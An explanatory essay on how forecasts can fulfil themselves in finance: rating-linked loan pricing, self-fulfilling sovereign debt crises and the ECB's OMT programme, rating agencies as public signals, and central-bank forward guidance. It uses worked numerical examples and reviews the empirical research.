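Some loans charge more interest when the borrower's rating falls, so the rating is partly a forecast of its own effects. Manso, Strulovici and Tchistyi (2010), in *Performance-Sensitive Debt*, show that a company whose interest rate rises as it weakens will default earlier than one that raised the same sum at a fixed rate. When a company earns too little to pay its interest, its shareholders must either put in more money or let it default, and a higher interest rate makes them give up sooner.

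Manso then added a rating agency whose only aim is accuracy. In his model a company's cash flow varies randomly, and its shareholders choose the level at which they default. The agency grades the company by its probability of default within a set period. If the agency becomes stricter, the company pays more interest and its shareholders default earlier. This raises the probability of default, so the stricter rating may be accurate. A lenient rating may also be accurate, because it keeps interest low and so makes default less likely.

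A simplified example shows how. Suppose a company owes $1,000 and must pay next year's interest from cash that is equally likely to be anywhere between $48 and $148. It defaults if the cash falls short. Its interest depends on which of three grades it receives, and each grade stands for a range of default probabilities:

| Grade | Default probability it stands for | Interest due | Actual default probability | After cash falls by $4 |
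|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Below 5% | $50 | 2% | 6% |
| Middle | 5% to 25% | $70 | 22% | 26% |
| Low | Above 25% | $100 | 52% | 56% |

Before the fall in cash, any of the three grades would be accurate if the agency gave it. The company has a 2% chance of default if it gets the high grade and a 52% chance if it gets the low one, and each figure matches its grade. In terms of the 1954 proofs, the reaction curve meets the diagonal more than once, so the agency can't choose a rating on accuracy alone.

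Suppose the agency has given the high grade and the company's prospects worsen slightly, so that its cash will be between $44 and $144. The high grade is no longer accurate, because the chance of default is 6%. The agency lowers the company to the middle grade, which raises its interest to $70 and its chance of default to 26%. That is too high for the middle grade, so the agency lowers the company again, and the chance rises to 56%. The company has lost two grades because of a $4 fall in cash. With interest fixed at $50, it would have lost one grade and had a 6% chance of default.

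Whether this happens depends on how a company's cash flow behaves. If random shocks to cash flow are permanent and proportional to the size of the cash flow, Manso finds only one accurate rating policy, and small shocks change ratings gradually. If cash flow tends to return to a normal level, there may be several accurate policies. In his example of such a company, bankruptcy destroys 20% of its value. The present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10% of the value of the company's assets under the strictest accurate policy and close to zero under the most lenient.

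Competition between agencies can decide whether their ratings end up strict or lenient. If a contract uses the lower of two ratings, one strict agency is enough to raise the interest rate and make the other agency's lenient rating wrong, so both end up strict. If the contract uses the higher rating, both end up lenient. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

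### Whether an agency should weigh the borrower's survival

Manso concludes that when several ratings are accurate, the agency should choose the one that gives the borrower the best chance of surviving. He suggests that borrowers pay the agency a small, continuing fee that stops if they default. An agency that puts accuracy first and the fee second would then choose the most lenient of the accurate ratings. His proposal is close to the existing system, in which borrowers pay for their own ratings.

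He also criticises the stress tests that Moody's adopted after Enron, which checked whether a company could survive if its triggers went off. The company in the example above would fail, since it has a 52% chance of default if it must pay $100. If the agency downgraded it for failing, the downgrade would set off the trigger and expose the company to that risk.

An agency with a reason to be lenient may be more lenient than accuracy allows. Herpfer and Maturana tested this by comparing how much a downgrade would cost different borrowers under their pricing grids. Borrowers whose cost was one standard deviation higher were 0.67 percentage points less likely to be downgraded in a given quarter, a 26% reduction from the average. When the agencies did downgrade these borrowers, they took longer to do so.

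Companies that expect to do well may accept steeper grids, which could produce the same pattern even if agencies were not lenient. Herpfer and Maturana therefore followed the same loans over time, because a company's grid is fixed while its rating moves towards or away from an expensive step, and they still found the pattern. Agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate and the client was potentially more profitable. The pattern also appeared after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly hide their problems.

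The evidence favours the simpler explanation that agencies are lenient to please the clients who pay them. Manso's argument could justify some of this leniency if costly downgrades pushed companies into default, but the median downgrade in Herpfer and Maturana's sample would have cost the borrower $520,000 a year, which is unlikely to decide whether a large company survives. The two researchers also found that, among companies with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default on a standard measure based on assets, debts and volatility. That difference should not exist if agencies were merely choosing among accurate ratings.

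Not all investors notice inflated ratings. Banks charged interest spreads about 6% higher on loans where the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that they expected the ratings to be inflated. They also sold these loans sooner and more often. The extra yield shrank within a year of the loans being made, so the funds that bought them received less compensation for the same risk.

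Lenient ratings can also encourage borrowers to take bad risks. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* models an agency whose inflated ratings let weak companies raise money and "gamble for resurrection" by making risky investments, because their shareholders have little left to lose. Manso's model excludes this by taking the company's cash flow as given. He acknowledges that strict ratings might be better if shareholders could change the company's investments.

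### The reforms of 2010 and the thresholds that remain

After the financial crisis, critics blamed inflated credit ratings on both the rating agencies and the rules that relied on their ratings (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, *The New Rules of the Rating Game*, 2015). Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became US law in July 2010, gave federal agencies a year to review their regulations for reliance on credit ratings. They then had to replace the ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. US bank regulators, for example, now require a bank to judge for itself whether a bond's issuer has an adequate capacity to repay.

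In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, published non-binding principles for reducing reliance on ratings. It asked authorities to remove ratings from laws and regulations where possible, and banks and investors to make their own credit assessments. Removing ratings was slow even where the law required it, and the SEC was still removing them from one of its trading rules in 2023.

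Dodd-Frank does not cover most of the thresholds in the table. US states regulate insurers, and their capital rules still use ratings. In 2021 the states replaced six broad risk categories with twenty narrower ones, which reduced the jump in capital requirements when a bond loses its investment-grade rating. A life insurer's requirement now rises from about 2.2% of the bond's value at BBB− to about 3.2% at BB+. Under the old categories, it rose from 1.3% to 4.6%.

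Outside the United States, international bank capital standards still allow regulators to base requirements on credit ratings. The European Central Bank generally lends against bonds only if a recognised agency rates them BBB− or better. In April 2020 it agreed to temporarily keep accepting many bonds that fell below that grade during the pandemic, so that downgrades would not cut banks off from its loans. A company with a rating trigger in its contracts must instead persuade its lenders to waive it.

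The reforms leave private contracts largely untouched. Investment funds can still promise to hold only investment-grade bonds, and lenders can still tie interest to a rating. Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies' reluctance to make costly downgrades changed little from 2001 to 2016, despite the reforms and the agencies' settlements with the US government over inflated ratings. Manso doubts that regulators can remove the feedback altogether, because investors will keep using ratings as long as they are informative.

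## Self-fulfilling sovereign debt crises

A company whose loan contract contains a pricing grid pays more interest when an agency downgrades it. A government can face the same feedback without such a clause, because governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones, and lenders decide at each sale what interest rate they want. If lenders fear a default, they ask for a higher rate, which can make the government default.

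### A loan with two correct forecasts

Suppose a government needs to borrow 100 for a year. Its revenue next year will be either 150 or 110, with equal probability. Lenders could earn 3% elsewhere, so they need an average payment of 103.

If lenders expect the government to pay in full, they ask for 103. The government can afford that even in a bad year, so they are right. Now suppose they expect it to default in a bad year, and expect to recover only 60 because a default disrupts the economy and leads to long disputes over what is left. They then need a larger payment, F, in a good year:

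½ × F + ½ × 60 = 103, so F = 146

The government can pay 146 if it has 150 but not if it has 110, so it defaults in a bad year and the lenders' forecast is again correct.

| | Lenders expect full payment | Lenders expect default in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Debt due next year | 103 | 146 |
| Good year (revenue 150) | Pays 103, keeps 47 | Pays 146, keeps 4 |
| Bad year (revenue 110) | Pays 103, keeps 7 | Defaults, lenders recover 60 |
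| Lenders' average payment | 103 | 103 |

Lenders receive 103 on average whether or not they fear default. If default destroys the other 50 of revenue, that fear leaves the country 25 worse off on average. Each column is a fixed point, so a trusted forecaster could announce a default probability of either 0% or 50% and be correct.

Lenders' fear can push a government into default only if it borrows enough. If this one borrowed only 80, frightened lenders would ask for about 105 in repayment, which it could pay even in a bad year. With the same revenues and the same recovery of 60, both outcomes are possible only if it borrows between about 82.5 and 102, and lenders' expectations then determine which one occurs. Above 102, frightened lenders would need to be repaid more than 150, so they would not lend at any rate. Above about 107, the government would default in a bad year even at 3%.

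### High interest rates and failed auctions

*Servicing the Public Debt* (Calvo, 1988) showed that when a government cannot commit itself in advance to repaying its bonds, several outcomes are possible, each consistent with what lenders expect. Calvo included governments that repay in money that has lost value through inflation. Lenders who expect inflation ask for high rates, and a government that owes those rates has more to gain from inflation. Calvo's possible remedies were linking bond payments to prices or capping the interest rate. In the example, a government that refused to pay more than 10% would never owe more than 110 and could always pay. *Sovereign Default* (Ayres, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) found the same loop between high rates and likely default in a variation of the standard modern model of government borrowing.

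This kind of crisis usually takes years to develop. Suppose a government's debt equals one year's national income, it refinances a seventh of the debt each year, and the interest rate on the refinanced debt rises by four percentage points. The extra interest is about 0.6% of national income in the first year and 1.7% by the third. *Debt crises, fast and slow* (2020) describes how the debt grows until an ordinary bad shock is enough to cause a default.

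Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe studied a faster crisis, in which the Mexican government could not sell enough new bonds in December 1994 and January 1995 to repay its old ones. *A Self-Fulfilling Model of Mexico's 1994-95 Debt Crisis* (1996) models a government that prefers to repay its old debt if it can sell new debt, but prefers to default if it cannot. Cole and Kehoe call the range of debt for which this is true the crisis zone.

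Suppose 100 of bonds fall due today and the government has 40 in cash. It plans to sell 60 of new bonds. If other lenders stay away from the auction, it defaults, and anyone who bought a new bond loses money. A lender who expects the others to stay away will therefore refuse to buy at any interest rate, and if all lenders refuse, the default they expected happens. In the model, lenders switch between buying and refusing because of a "sunspot", an event that has no bearing on the government's finances but changes what lenders expect of each other. A published forecast could play that role even if it contained no information.

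In Calvo's model, lenders keep lending, at a rate that eventually ruins the borrower, whereas in Cole and Kehoe's they stop lending. Kehoe (1998), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, explains that a government can make the second kind of crisis less likely by selling longer-term bonds, so that less debt falls due at any one time. Bocola and Dovis (2019), in another paper called *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, calculate how much debt creates this risk in a model fitted to Italy. With an average maturity of five years, debt of 63% of annual output is enough to expose the government to a failed auction in an average year, whereas with an average maturity of eight years the debt must exceed 100%.

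Real crises can combine the two mechanisms. *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises, Revisited* (Aguiar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017) shows that a government in a crisis may sell even more debt at very low prices when some time passes between an auction and the repayment of old bonds. *Multiplicity in Sovereign Default Models* notes that earlier studies had considered only one mechanism at a time.

### The euro area from 2010 to 2011

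Economists usually measure fear of default by the spread, the difference between a government's ten-year bond yield and Germany's. Greek, Irish, Portuguese and Spanish spreads rose steeply from 2010. The United States and the United Kingdom had no such crisis, although their debts had grown faster since 2007 than the euro area's.

De Grauwe and Ji (2013, *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*) attribute the difference between Britain and Spain to the currency each borrows in. The British government borrows in pounds, and its central bank can always create pounds to repay bondholders. Spain borrows in euros, which it cannot create, so its lenders have reason to worry that it will run out of cash. If they sell their Spanish bonds, Spain's interest rate rises, its economy weakens and its tax revenue falls.

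To test this, De Grauwe and Ji compared ten euro-area countries with 14 countries that had their own currencies, from 2000 to the third quarter of 2011. They estimated how spreads varied with public debt, economic growth, the trade position and competitiveness, then measured the movement in spreads each quarter that these variables did not explain. In the third quarter of 2011 the unexplained part was 5.1 percentage points for Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, about 1 point for the other euro-area countries, and close to zero for the countries with their own currencies.

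Investors also became more sensitive to debt. Before the financial crisis, an extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to national income made no detectable difference to a euro-area country's spread. Afterwards, it was associated with about 1.2 percentage points of extra spread, compared with about 0.25 in countries with their own currencies.

These results fit the theory, but an unexplained rise in spreads is not necessarily self-fulfilling. The quarterly estimates pick up anything outside the variables that affected the four countries together, such as expected bank rescues or worse growth prospects. De Grauwe and Ji also think that investors had ignored the risk of these countries' debts before 2008, so part of the later rise may have corrected that mistake. The comparison with other currencies is more persuasive, because it shows that similar debts led to very different spreads. Investors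 in British bonds may have expected losses too, but from inflation or a weaker pound.

### Draghi's promise and the unused bond programme

In the last week of July 2012 Spain's ten-year borrowing cost reached 7.6%, a euro-area record, according to EUobserver. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told investors in London that the bank was, within its mandate, "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro" (ECB, *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*, 2012). DW's *ECB policy u-turn* (2013) notes that journalists often left out the words about the mandate.

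On 2 August Draghi said that the ECB might buy government bonds, and on 6 September the bank set out the terms of a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). The ECB would buy bonds with up to three years left to run, with no preset limit on the amount, and would accept the same losses as other bondholders in a default. To qualify, a government had to join a European aid programme and meet its conditions, and none ever applied for the purchases.

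Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured the change in bond yields on the day of each of the three announcements and the day after, controlling for surprises in 151 kinds of economic data published in the period. Together the announcements lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points and ten-year yields by about one, while German and French yields hardly changed. Yields did not rebound within five days, and Italy's spread kept falling well into 2013.

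The self-fulfilling theory can explain how an unused programme could do this. If a central bank in the earlier example offers to lend the government 100 in return for 105, the government no longer has to accept a rate that leaves it owing 146. It can pay 105 in either year, so private lenders can safely ask for 103, and the central bank never lends anything.

But the announcement could also have lowered yields by promising a subsidy. If the government needed to borrow 120, it would default in a bad year even at 5% interest, and a lender at that rate would get back only 93 on average. Private investors would still buy its bonds if they expected to sell them to the central bank before a default. In that case the programme would have moved the losses to the central bank without making default less likely.

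*ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* estimates that 37% of the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese yields came from lower default risk, 13% from less fear that a country would leave the euro and repay in a new currency, and 50% from easing a shortage of willing buyers for particular bonds. These figures also cover an earlier programme under which the ECB did buy bonds, so the shares for OMT alone may differ. They also cannot show whether default risk fell because the bad outcome had become impossible or because investors expected a rescue.

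### How much of Italy's spread was fundamental

Bocola and Dovis tried to separate fear from fundamentals (the state of the economy and the public finances) by looking at which bonds the Italian government sold. A government that fears a failed auction should sell longer-term bonds. If the problem is a weak economy, they argue, it should sell shorter-term bonds, which are cheaper to issue because lenders know a government that must refinance soon has more reason to be careful.

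The average maturity of Italy's new bonds fell from 8 years in 2009 to 5.5 years in 2012. Long-term bonds became more expensive to issue during the crisis, which could also have led Italy to borrow for shorter terms, but Bocola and Dovis found that the increase was too small to explain the change. They estimate that the risk of a failed auction accounted for 13% of Italy's spread on average between 2008 and mid-2012, and about 30% (0.75 of 2.5 percentage points) by the second quarter of 2012.

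The case for fundamentals is strong. Italy's output went from 4% above its trend in early 2008 to 5% below it in mid-2012, and its debt rose by about 20 percentage points of output. In a simple regression, those two variables and their interaction explain 68% of the variation in Italy's spread. Governments sometimes lengthen their debts when they fear a failed auction, as the method assumes. Russia, for example, sold two 30-year bonds in June 1998, weeks before it defaulted.

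But the 13% figure covers only Cole and Kehoe's mechanism. Bocola and Dovis say their analysis does not address Calvo's, in which lenders keep buying at a ruinous interest rate. Their model also fails to reproduce the jump in Italy's spread in the second half of 2011, the part of the episode that looks most self-fulfilling, and they treat the difference as measurement error. When they left out the data on maturity, the risk of a failed auction explained most of the jump. But the model then implied a half-year rise in the average life of Italy's debt, which in fact fell by 0.2 years.

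Lenders' fear can also change the fundamentals. If a high interest rate deepens a recession and adds to the debt, a regression will attribute the spread to output and debt, even if fear caused both to worsen. Soros made the same point about share prices, which can change the fundamentals of the companies.

De Grauwe and Ji's result for Italy may be close to Bocola and Dovis's. De Grauwe and Ji group Italy with the stronger countries, whose unexplained spread averaged about 1 point in late 2011. Their 5-point figure applies to Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, which Bocola and Dovis did not study.

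Bocola and Dovis also tested whether the ECB's programme only removed the danger of failed auctions. If so, Italy's spread should have matched the level their model predicts without that danger. For the second quarter of 2013, the model predicts a spread 0.6 points higher than before the announcement, because the economy had weakened further, but the actual spread had fallen by 2.15 points. They conclude that investors partly expected a bailout. That is plausible, but the ECB could also have lowered the spread by breaking Calvo's loop, which their model leaves out.

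### Ratings as a signal to other lenders

A lender deciding whether to renew a loan wants to know what other lenders will do. A credit rating helps because it is a public signal, one that everyone sees and knows the others see. In May 2010 Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy, the leaders of Germany and France, complained that an agency had downgraded Greece before anyone knew the size of its rescue package, and asked whether agencies help to spread crises.

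*An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2014) models a rating agency that cares only about making correct predictions. Many lenders choose between taking their money back now and renewing the loan for a larger payment later. If too many withdraw, the borrower defaults and those who renewed get nothing. Each lender has a rough private estimate of the borrower's reserves, and they all see the same rating, either good or bad. The agency scores 1 if a borrower with a good rating survives or one with a bad rating defaults, and 0 otherwise.

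Suppose cash is scarce, so lenders will renew their loans only if they think the borrower has at least an 80% chance of surviving. The agency gives good ratings to borrowers with much lower chances than that, so a good rating does little to reassure lenders, but a bad one worries them and makes more of them leave. An agency that is unsure about a borrower is therefore more likely to be right if it gives a bad rating, because the rating itself makes default more likely. When cash is plentiful, lenders renew easily, good ratings prevent defaults, and the agency is too generous.

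In both cases the agency is right more often than an observer with the same information but no influence on lenders would be, because its forecasts affect what lenders do. This can happen without the agency lying or taking money from borrowers.

The effect disappears when lenders need roughly even odds to renew, because they and the agency then use the same standard. The model assumes that the agency knows less about the borrower than each lender does. If its rating were more precise than the lenders' own estimates, several outcomes would again be possible.

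Manso's model favours lenient rating agencies, but Holden and colleagues argue that leniency leads to more defaults if lenders know about it, because they ignore the agency's good ratings and take its bad ones more seriously. Manso assumes that a loan's interest rate follows the rating automatically, which is true of a company's pricing grid but not of a government's bond auctions. Holden and colleagues' reasoning therefore applies better to government debt, provided lenders know that the agency is lenient.

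### Whether downgrades lead or follow spreads

If rating agencies downgrade governments because spreads have risen, a downgrade that precedes a further rise may only reflect what investors already thought. De Grauwe and Ji therefore left ratings out of their estimates, warning that including them would overstate how much of the spread fundamentals explain.

*Endogenous Credit Ratings* (Jorge, 2012) models how bond prices and credit ratings influence each other. The rating agency combines bond prices with its own information, and lenders then give the rating more weight than its accuracy deserves because they know others will act on it. This overreaction is greatest when a government is close to being unable to refinance its debt. A small error by the agency can then lead to a sharp downgrade and push a solvent government into default. Jorge therefore suggests that rules referring to ratings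 be suspended during crises.

The evidence is also mixed. Afonso, Furceri and Gomes found in 2012 that European spreads responded mainly to bad rating news, and that over one to two weeks changes in ratings and in spreads each helped to predict the other. This fits Jorge's loop, but the same pattern would appear if agencies and investors reacted to the same news at slightly different speeds. Holden and colleagues describe the research on whether ratings amplify booms and crises as scant and inconclusive. A 1999 study argued that agencies made the East Asian crisis worse by relying more on their own judgement than on economic data, while another that year found a more neutral effect.

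### The European calendar and France in 2025

European governments complained that downgrades came at the worst moments of the crisis, and in 2013 the European Union restricted when agencies may publish sovereign ratings. Each December an agency must publish the dates on which it will issue these ratings the following year, with at most three dates for a country that has not asked for a rating. The dates must be Fridays, and the agency must publish after European markets close and at least an hour before they reopen. It may depart from the calendar only if its other legal duties require it, and it must explain why.

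The calendar gives investors a weekend to read a report before they trade, and stops an agency from choosing to publish during a panic. Fixed dates also help researchers, because a date set months earlier cannot depend on that week's news. But investors who know the date have more reason to trade beforehand, and other news can arrive over the weekend, as it did after the American downgrade of May 2025.

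Fitch cut France from AA− to A+ on Friday 12 September 2025, four days after parliament voted out the government in a dispute over the budget. S&P made the same cut on Friday 17 October, about six weeks before its scheduled review. French ten-year yields moved by only a few hundredths of a percentage point on the Monday after each decision. The gap between French and German yields was already about 0.8 points, up from about 0.5 before President Macron called a snap election in June 2024, so the agencies seem to have followed investors here.

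Investors may have expected the downgrades, so the small response does not prove that ratings had no effect. Few rules forced anyone to sell, because EU capital rules let banks treat euro-area government bonds as risk-free whatever their rating. France could also still borrow for ten years at about 3.5%, so it was far from the point at which lenders in Jorge's model begin to watch each other.

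## Central-bank announcements and forward guidance

A central bank sets the short-term interest rate it forecasts, so its forecast is partly a statement of what it intends to do, and it can make the forecast correct by doing it. An analyst or a rating agency has no such power over the price or default it forecasts. Mario Draghi's promise of July 2012 could lower Italian and Spanish yields because the ECB had the power to keep it.

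The Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank, sets a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) votes on the target at scheduled meetings. Most households and companies borrow for longer, at rates that depend on what investors expect the overnight rate to be. If investors expect 2% this year and 4% next year, a two-year bond yields about 3%. If the Fed says the rate will stay at 2% and investors believe it, the yield falls to about 2% immediately, although the Fed has not changed its target. Economists call such statements forward guidance.

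### Predictions and promises

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguish guidance that predicts from guidance that commits. They call a prediction Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, and a commitment Odyssean, after Odysseus, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Campbell and colleagues express the difference in a formula:

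Federal funds rate = rule(economic conditions) + deviation from the rule

The Fed's policy rule describes how it normally responds to the economy. In Delphic guidance, the Fed forecasts the economy and its own normal response, while in Odyssean guidance it promises to deviate from the rule in the future.

A central bank's statement about future interest rates can be good or bad news, depending on whether investors take it as a promise or a prediction. Suppose the Fed says it will keep its rate near zero for two years. As a prediction, this means that the Fed expects the economy to stay weak, and companies may cut their investment plans. But if the Fed is promising to keep borrowing cheap even if the economy recovers sooner, companies may bring investment forward. Two-year yields fall either way, so they can't show how investors interpreted the statement.

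A central bank has most reason to promise to keep its rate near zero when the rate is already there and it has little room to cut. But Campbell and colleagues point out that the bank will be tempted to break the promise, because the rule describes what it prefers to do. If the economy recovers early and the rule calls for 3%, the bank has already had the benefit of the promise and would now like to raise the rate. Investors know this. If they think there is an even chance that the bank will keep its word, they expect a rate of about 1.5%, so the promise lowers the rate they expect by only half as much as it would if they fully believed it.

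### Measuring the surprise with futures

As with a downgrade that investors expect, only the unexpected part of a Fed decision should move bond prices on the day. Kuttner (2000), in *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates*, measured that part with federal funds futures, contracts whose payment depends on the average federal funds rate over a calendar month. If the Fed does what traders expect, the futures rate stays where it was. If it surprises them, the rate moves, but only in proportion to the days left in the month. The calculation corrects for this:

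Surprise = change in the futures rate × D / (D − d)

Here D is the number of days in the month and d is the date of the announcement.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson, 2005) applied the formula to a 30-minute window, from ten minutes before each announcement to twenty minutes after. On 9 April 1992 the Fed cut its target from 4% to 3.75%. The Fed did not yet announce such decisions, but at 11:30 a.m. it added a large amount of reserves to the banking system, and traders correctly inferred the cut. The futures rate for April fell by 0.15 percentage points to 3.85%. Nine of the month's thirty days had passed at the old rate, so the surprise was −0.15 × 30/21, or about −0.21 points. Kuttner, who compared closing prices on successive days, got −0.24. By either measure, investors had expected almost none of the cut.

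A surprise can also have the opposite sign to the decision. On 25 June 2003 the Fed cut its target rate by 0.25 percentage points when many investors expected 0.50. Futures rates rose, so the cut counts as a surprise increase of 0.13 percentage points.

The short window matters most when other news comes out on the same day. A very weak employment report at 8:30 a.m. on 4 September 1992 immediately led investors to expect a rate cut, which the Fed made later that morning. The measured surprise is −0.22 percentage points in daily data but zero in the 30-minute window, because the employment report had already moved the futures rate.

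Kuttner examined 42 changes in the Fed's interest-rate target from June 1989 to February 2000. When he did not separate the expected and unexpected parts of each change, he found that a one-percentage-point increase in the target raised the ten-year yield by a statistically insignificant 0.04 points. When he separated them, a one-point surprise increase raised the yield by about 0.32 points, and the expected part had no significant effect. Earlier researchers had found little connection between the Fed's decisions and long-term rates because they included decisions that investors had already traded on.

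Casini and McCloskey (2025), in *Identification, Estimation and Inference in High-Frequency Event Study Regressions*, warn that researchers rely too much on the narrowness of the event window alone. If the Fed does almost exactly what investors expect, ordinary trading may account for much of the price movement even in a thirty-minute window.

### Today's rate and its future path

On 28 January 2004 the Fed left its target unchanged, as investors had fully expected, so the formula above gives a surprise of about zero. Yet two-year yields rose by 0.20 points and five-year yields by 0.25 points within half an hour. The FOMC had replaced a phrase saying that it could keep policy loose "for a considerable period" with one saying that it could be "patient", and investors concluded that rates would rise sooner.

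To capture such cases, Gürkaynak and colleagues looked at how five futures rates, which together cover the following year, moved around 138 announcements from 1990 to 2004. One kind of surprise was not enough to explain the movements, but two were. The target surprise is the unexpected change in today's rate. The path surprise is any other change in the rates that investors expect over the next year. They scaled the two so that each moves the expected rate a year ahead by the same amount, 0.55 points, and then compared their effects on other prices:

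| | Target surprise of one point | Path surprise of the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year yield | +0.48 points | +0.41 points |
| Five-year yield | +0.28 points | +0.37 points |
| Ten-year yield | +0.13 points | +0.28 points |
| S&P 500 share index | −4.3% | −1.0% (not statistically significant) |

The path surprise accounts for about nine-tenths of the movement in ten-year yields that the two surprises together explain. The estimate for the target surprise is less than half of Kuttner's. It comes from a later period and includes meetings at which the Fed left its rate unchanged.

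The path surprise measures whatever the target surprise doesn't explain, so words don't necessarily cause it. But nine of the ten largest path surprises came on days when the FOMC issued a statement. The exception was December 1994, when investors expected a rate increase and the Fed didn't make one. The release of the FOMC's minutes on 4 January 2005 provided a further check because it came with no decision. Ten-year yields rose by 0.041 percentage points, while the estimates predicted 0.033.

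Share prices respond less to a surprise about future interest rates than to one about the current rate, perhaps because investors think a hint of higher rates means the Fed expects a stronger economy. Gürkaynak and colleagues do not regard the Fed's statements as a separate tool from interest rates, because investors react to the statements in the expectation that the Fed will act on them later.

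### Why investors give public signals extra weight

Each investor starts with a private estimate of where rates should go. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show why even rational investors may move too far towards the Fed's view after the Fed speaks.

In their model, people want their actions to be close to both the truth and what others do, as traders do when they try to guess what other traders will pay. The strength of the wish to match others is r, between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error.

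Suppose the public signal is 4%, an investor's private signal is 3%, and the two are equally precise. Her best estimate of the truth is 3.5%. To match other investors, she must also guess what they will do. She expects their private signals to average 3.5%, but she knows they have all seen the 4%. If they give the two signals equal weight, their average choice will be 3.75%. With r at 0.5, she chooses the midpoint of 3.5% and 3.75%, which is 3.625%. The others reason the same way, which moves their average closer to 4%, so she moves closer too. Her choice settles at about 3.67%.

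In general, the weight on the public signal is

a / (a + b(1 − r))

where a is the precision of the public signal and b that of the private one. With a and b both at 1 and r at 0.5, the weight is 0.67. Accuracy alone would justify 0.5. Any error in the public signal therefore has a larger effect than it should. Morris and Shin mention that Australia began to publish its trade figures quarterly instead of monthly because officials thought errors in the monthly numbers were making markets too volatile.

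More public information can then make people's choices less accurate, but only if the public signal is less precise than the private ones. Svensson (2006) made this reply in a comment whose title claims that the 2002 paper "Is Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con". The average squared error of people's choices in the model is

(a + b(1 − r)²) / (a + b(1 − r))²

With both precisions at 1 and r at 0.5, the error is 0.56. It would be 0.50 if people gave the public signal only the weight its precision justified, and 1 if there were no public signal. The extra weight loses a little of the benefit, but publication still reduces the error by 44%.

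Publishing a public signal leaves people less accurate than having none only if its precision, a, is below b(2r − 1), where b is the precision of the private signals. This cannot happen when r is 0.5 or less. When r is 0.75, the public signal must have less than half the precision of the private ones, and when r is 0.9, less than 80%. If it has one-eighth of their precision and r is 0.75, people give it a weight of one-third when one-ninth would minimize their error, and the average squared error rises from 1 without the public signal to 1.33 with it. Making an already public signal more precise can increase the error only if its precision is below one-eighth of the private signals'. Above that level, extra precision reduces the error for any value of r.

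Svensson's reply is persuasive for guidance about interest rates, since a central bank should know its own intentions better than investors do. Morris and Shin largely agree, and worry more about central bankers' views on questions such as the right level of share prices, where they may know no more than investors. But the calculation assumes that private signals stay as precise as before. If investors do less research because the Fed tells them what to expect, private signals become less precise, and nobody is well placed to notice when the Fed is wrong.

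### Reading its own words in market prices

The central bank also loses information when investors rely on its statements. Central banks look at bond yields and futures to learn what investors think about the economy, and Gürkaynak and colleagues cite evidence that the Fed's decisions respond to share prices. But if market prices mostly reflect what the bank has just said, the bank learns little from them. Morris and Shin examined this problem in a 2018 paper on forward guidance.

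The pass-through equation shows how it arises. Suppose the Fed says that its rate will be 3% in a year, and the futures market then settles at 3.25%. The Fed might conclude that investors nearly agree with it. What investors would have expected without the guidance depends on the pass-through, k:

| Pass-through k | What investors would have expected without guidance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.75 | 4.0% |
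| 0.9 | 5.5% |

The Fed can see the 3.25% futures rate but not k, the weight investors give its forecast. Even if it knew that k was 0.9, an error of 0.05 points in the futures rate would cause an error of 0.5 points in its estimate of investors' own view. The more investors trust a central bank, the less it can learn from their prices, so it is more likely to mistake the influence of its own forecast for independent confirmation.

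### Release times and blackout periods

The Fed releases each decision to everyone at the same time, whereas brokers may send research to their clients first. The FOMC began announcing its decisions by press release in February 1994. Before that, traders had to work out most decisions from the Fed's dealings with banks, which favoured those who watched most closely.

Simultaneous release works less well if some markets are closed. On 18 December 1990 the Fed announced a cut in its discount rate at 3:30 p.m., and investors correctly took it as a sign that the federal funds rate had fallen too. Share and bond traders could respond immediately, but the futures market had already closed, so Kuttner had to measure the surprise in the federal funds rate from the next morning's opening futures price.

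The Fed also imposes a blackout period, in which its policymakers do not speak publicly about monetary policy. It runs from the second Saturday before a meeting until the Thursday after it. This stops officials from moving prices with hints just before a vote, and it makes the announcement easier to study, because investors get less policy news beforehand. Neither rule limits how strongly investors react to the announcement, or what officials say between blackouts.

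### The Fed drops forward guidance in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Fed in May 2026, has tried to reduce that influence by saying less. He had argued that guidance constrains the Fed's later decisions, according to Business Standard's *Kevin Warsh puts stamp on Fed with immediate changes to usual routine*. A central bank that has forecast a rate may feel obliged to set it even after the economy has changed, which makes the forecast come true but results in worse policy.

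At Warsh's first meeting, on 17 June, the FOMC cut its statement to about 130 words and removed all forward guidance. The National's *Kevin Warsh seeks overhaul of Federal Reserve operations* (2026) reported that he was also the only one of its 19 members to withhold his projections from the "dot plot", a chart of where each member expects interest rates to go. Nine of the other 18 expected at least one increase that year. Investors came to see an increase as more likely, and the S&P 500 fell 1.21%.

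It is hard to tell how much of the fall the dot plot caused. Richter (2026), in *“Regime Change” at the Fed*, notes that the FOMC also deleted a phrase that had pointed towards further rate cuts. As in January 2004, removing guidance gave investors new information about where rates were going. Warsh's press conference and his plans to overhaul the Fed could also have affected prices that afternoon.

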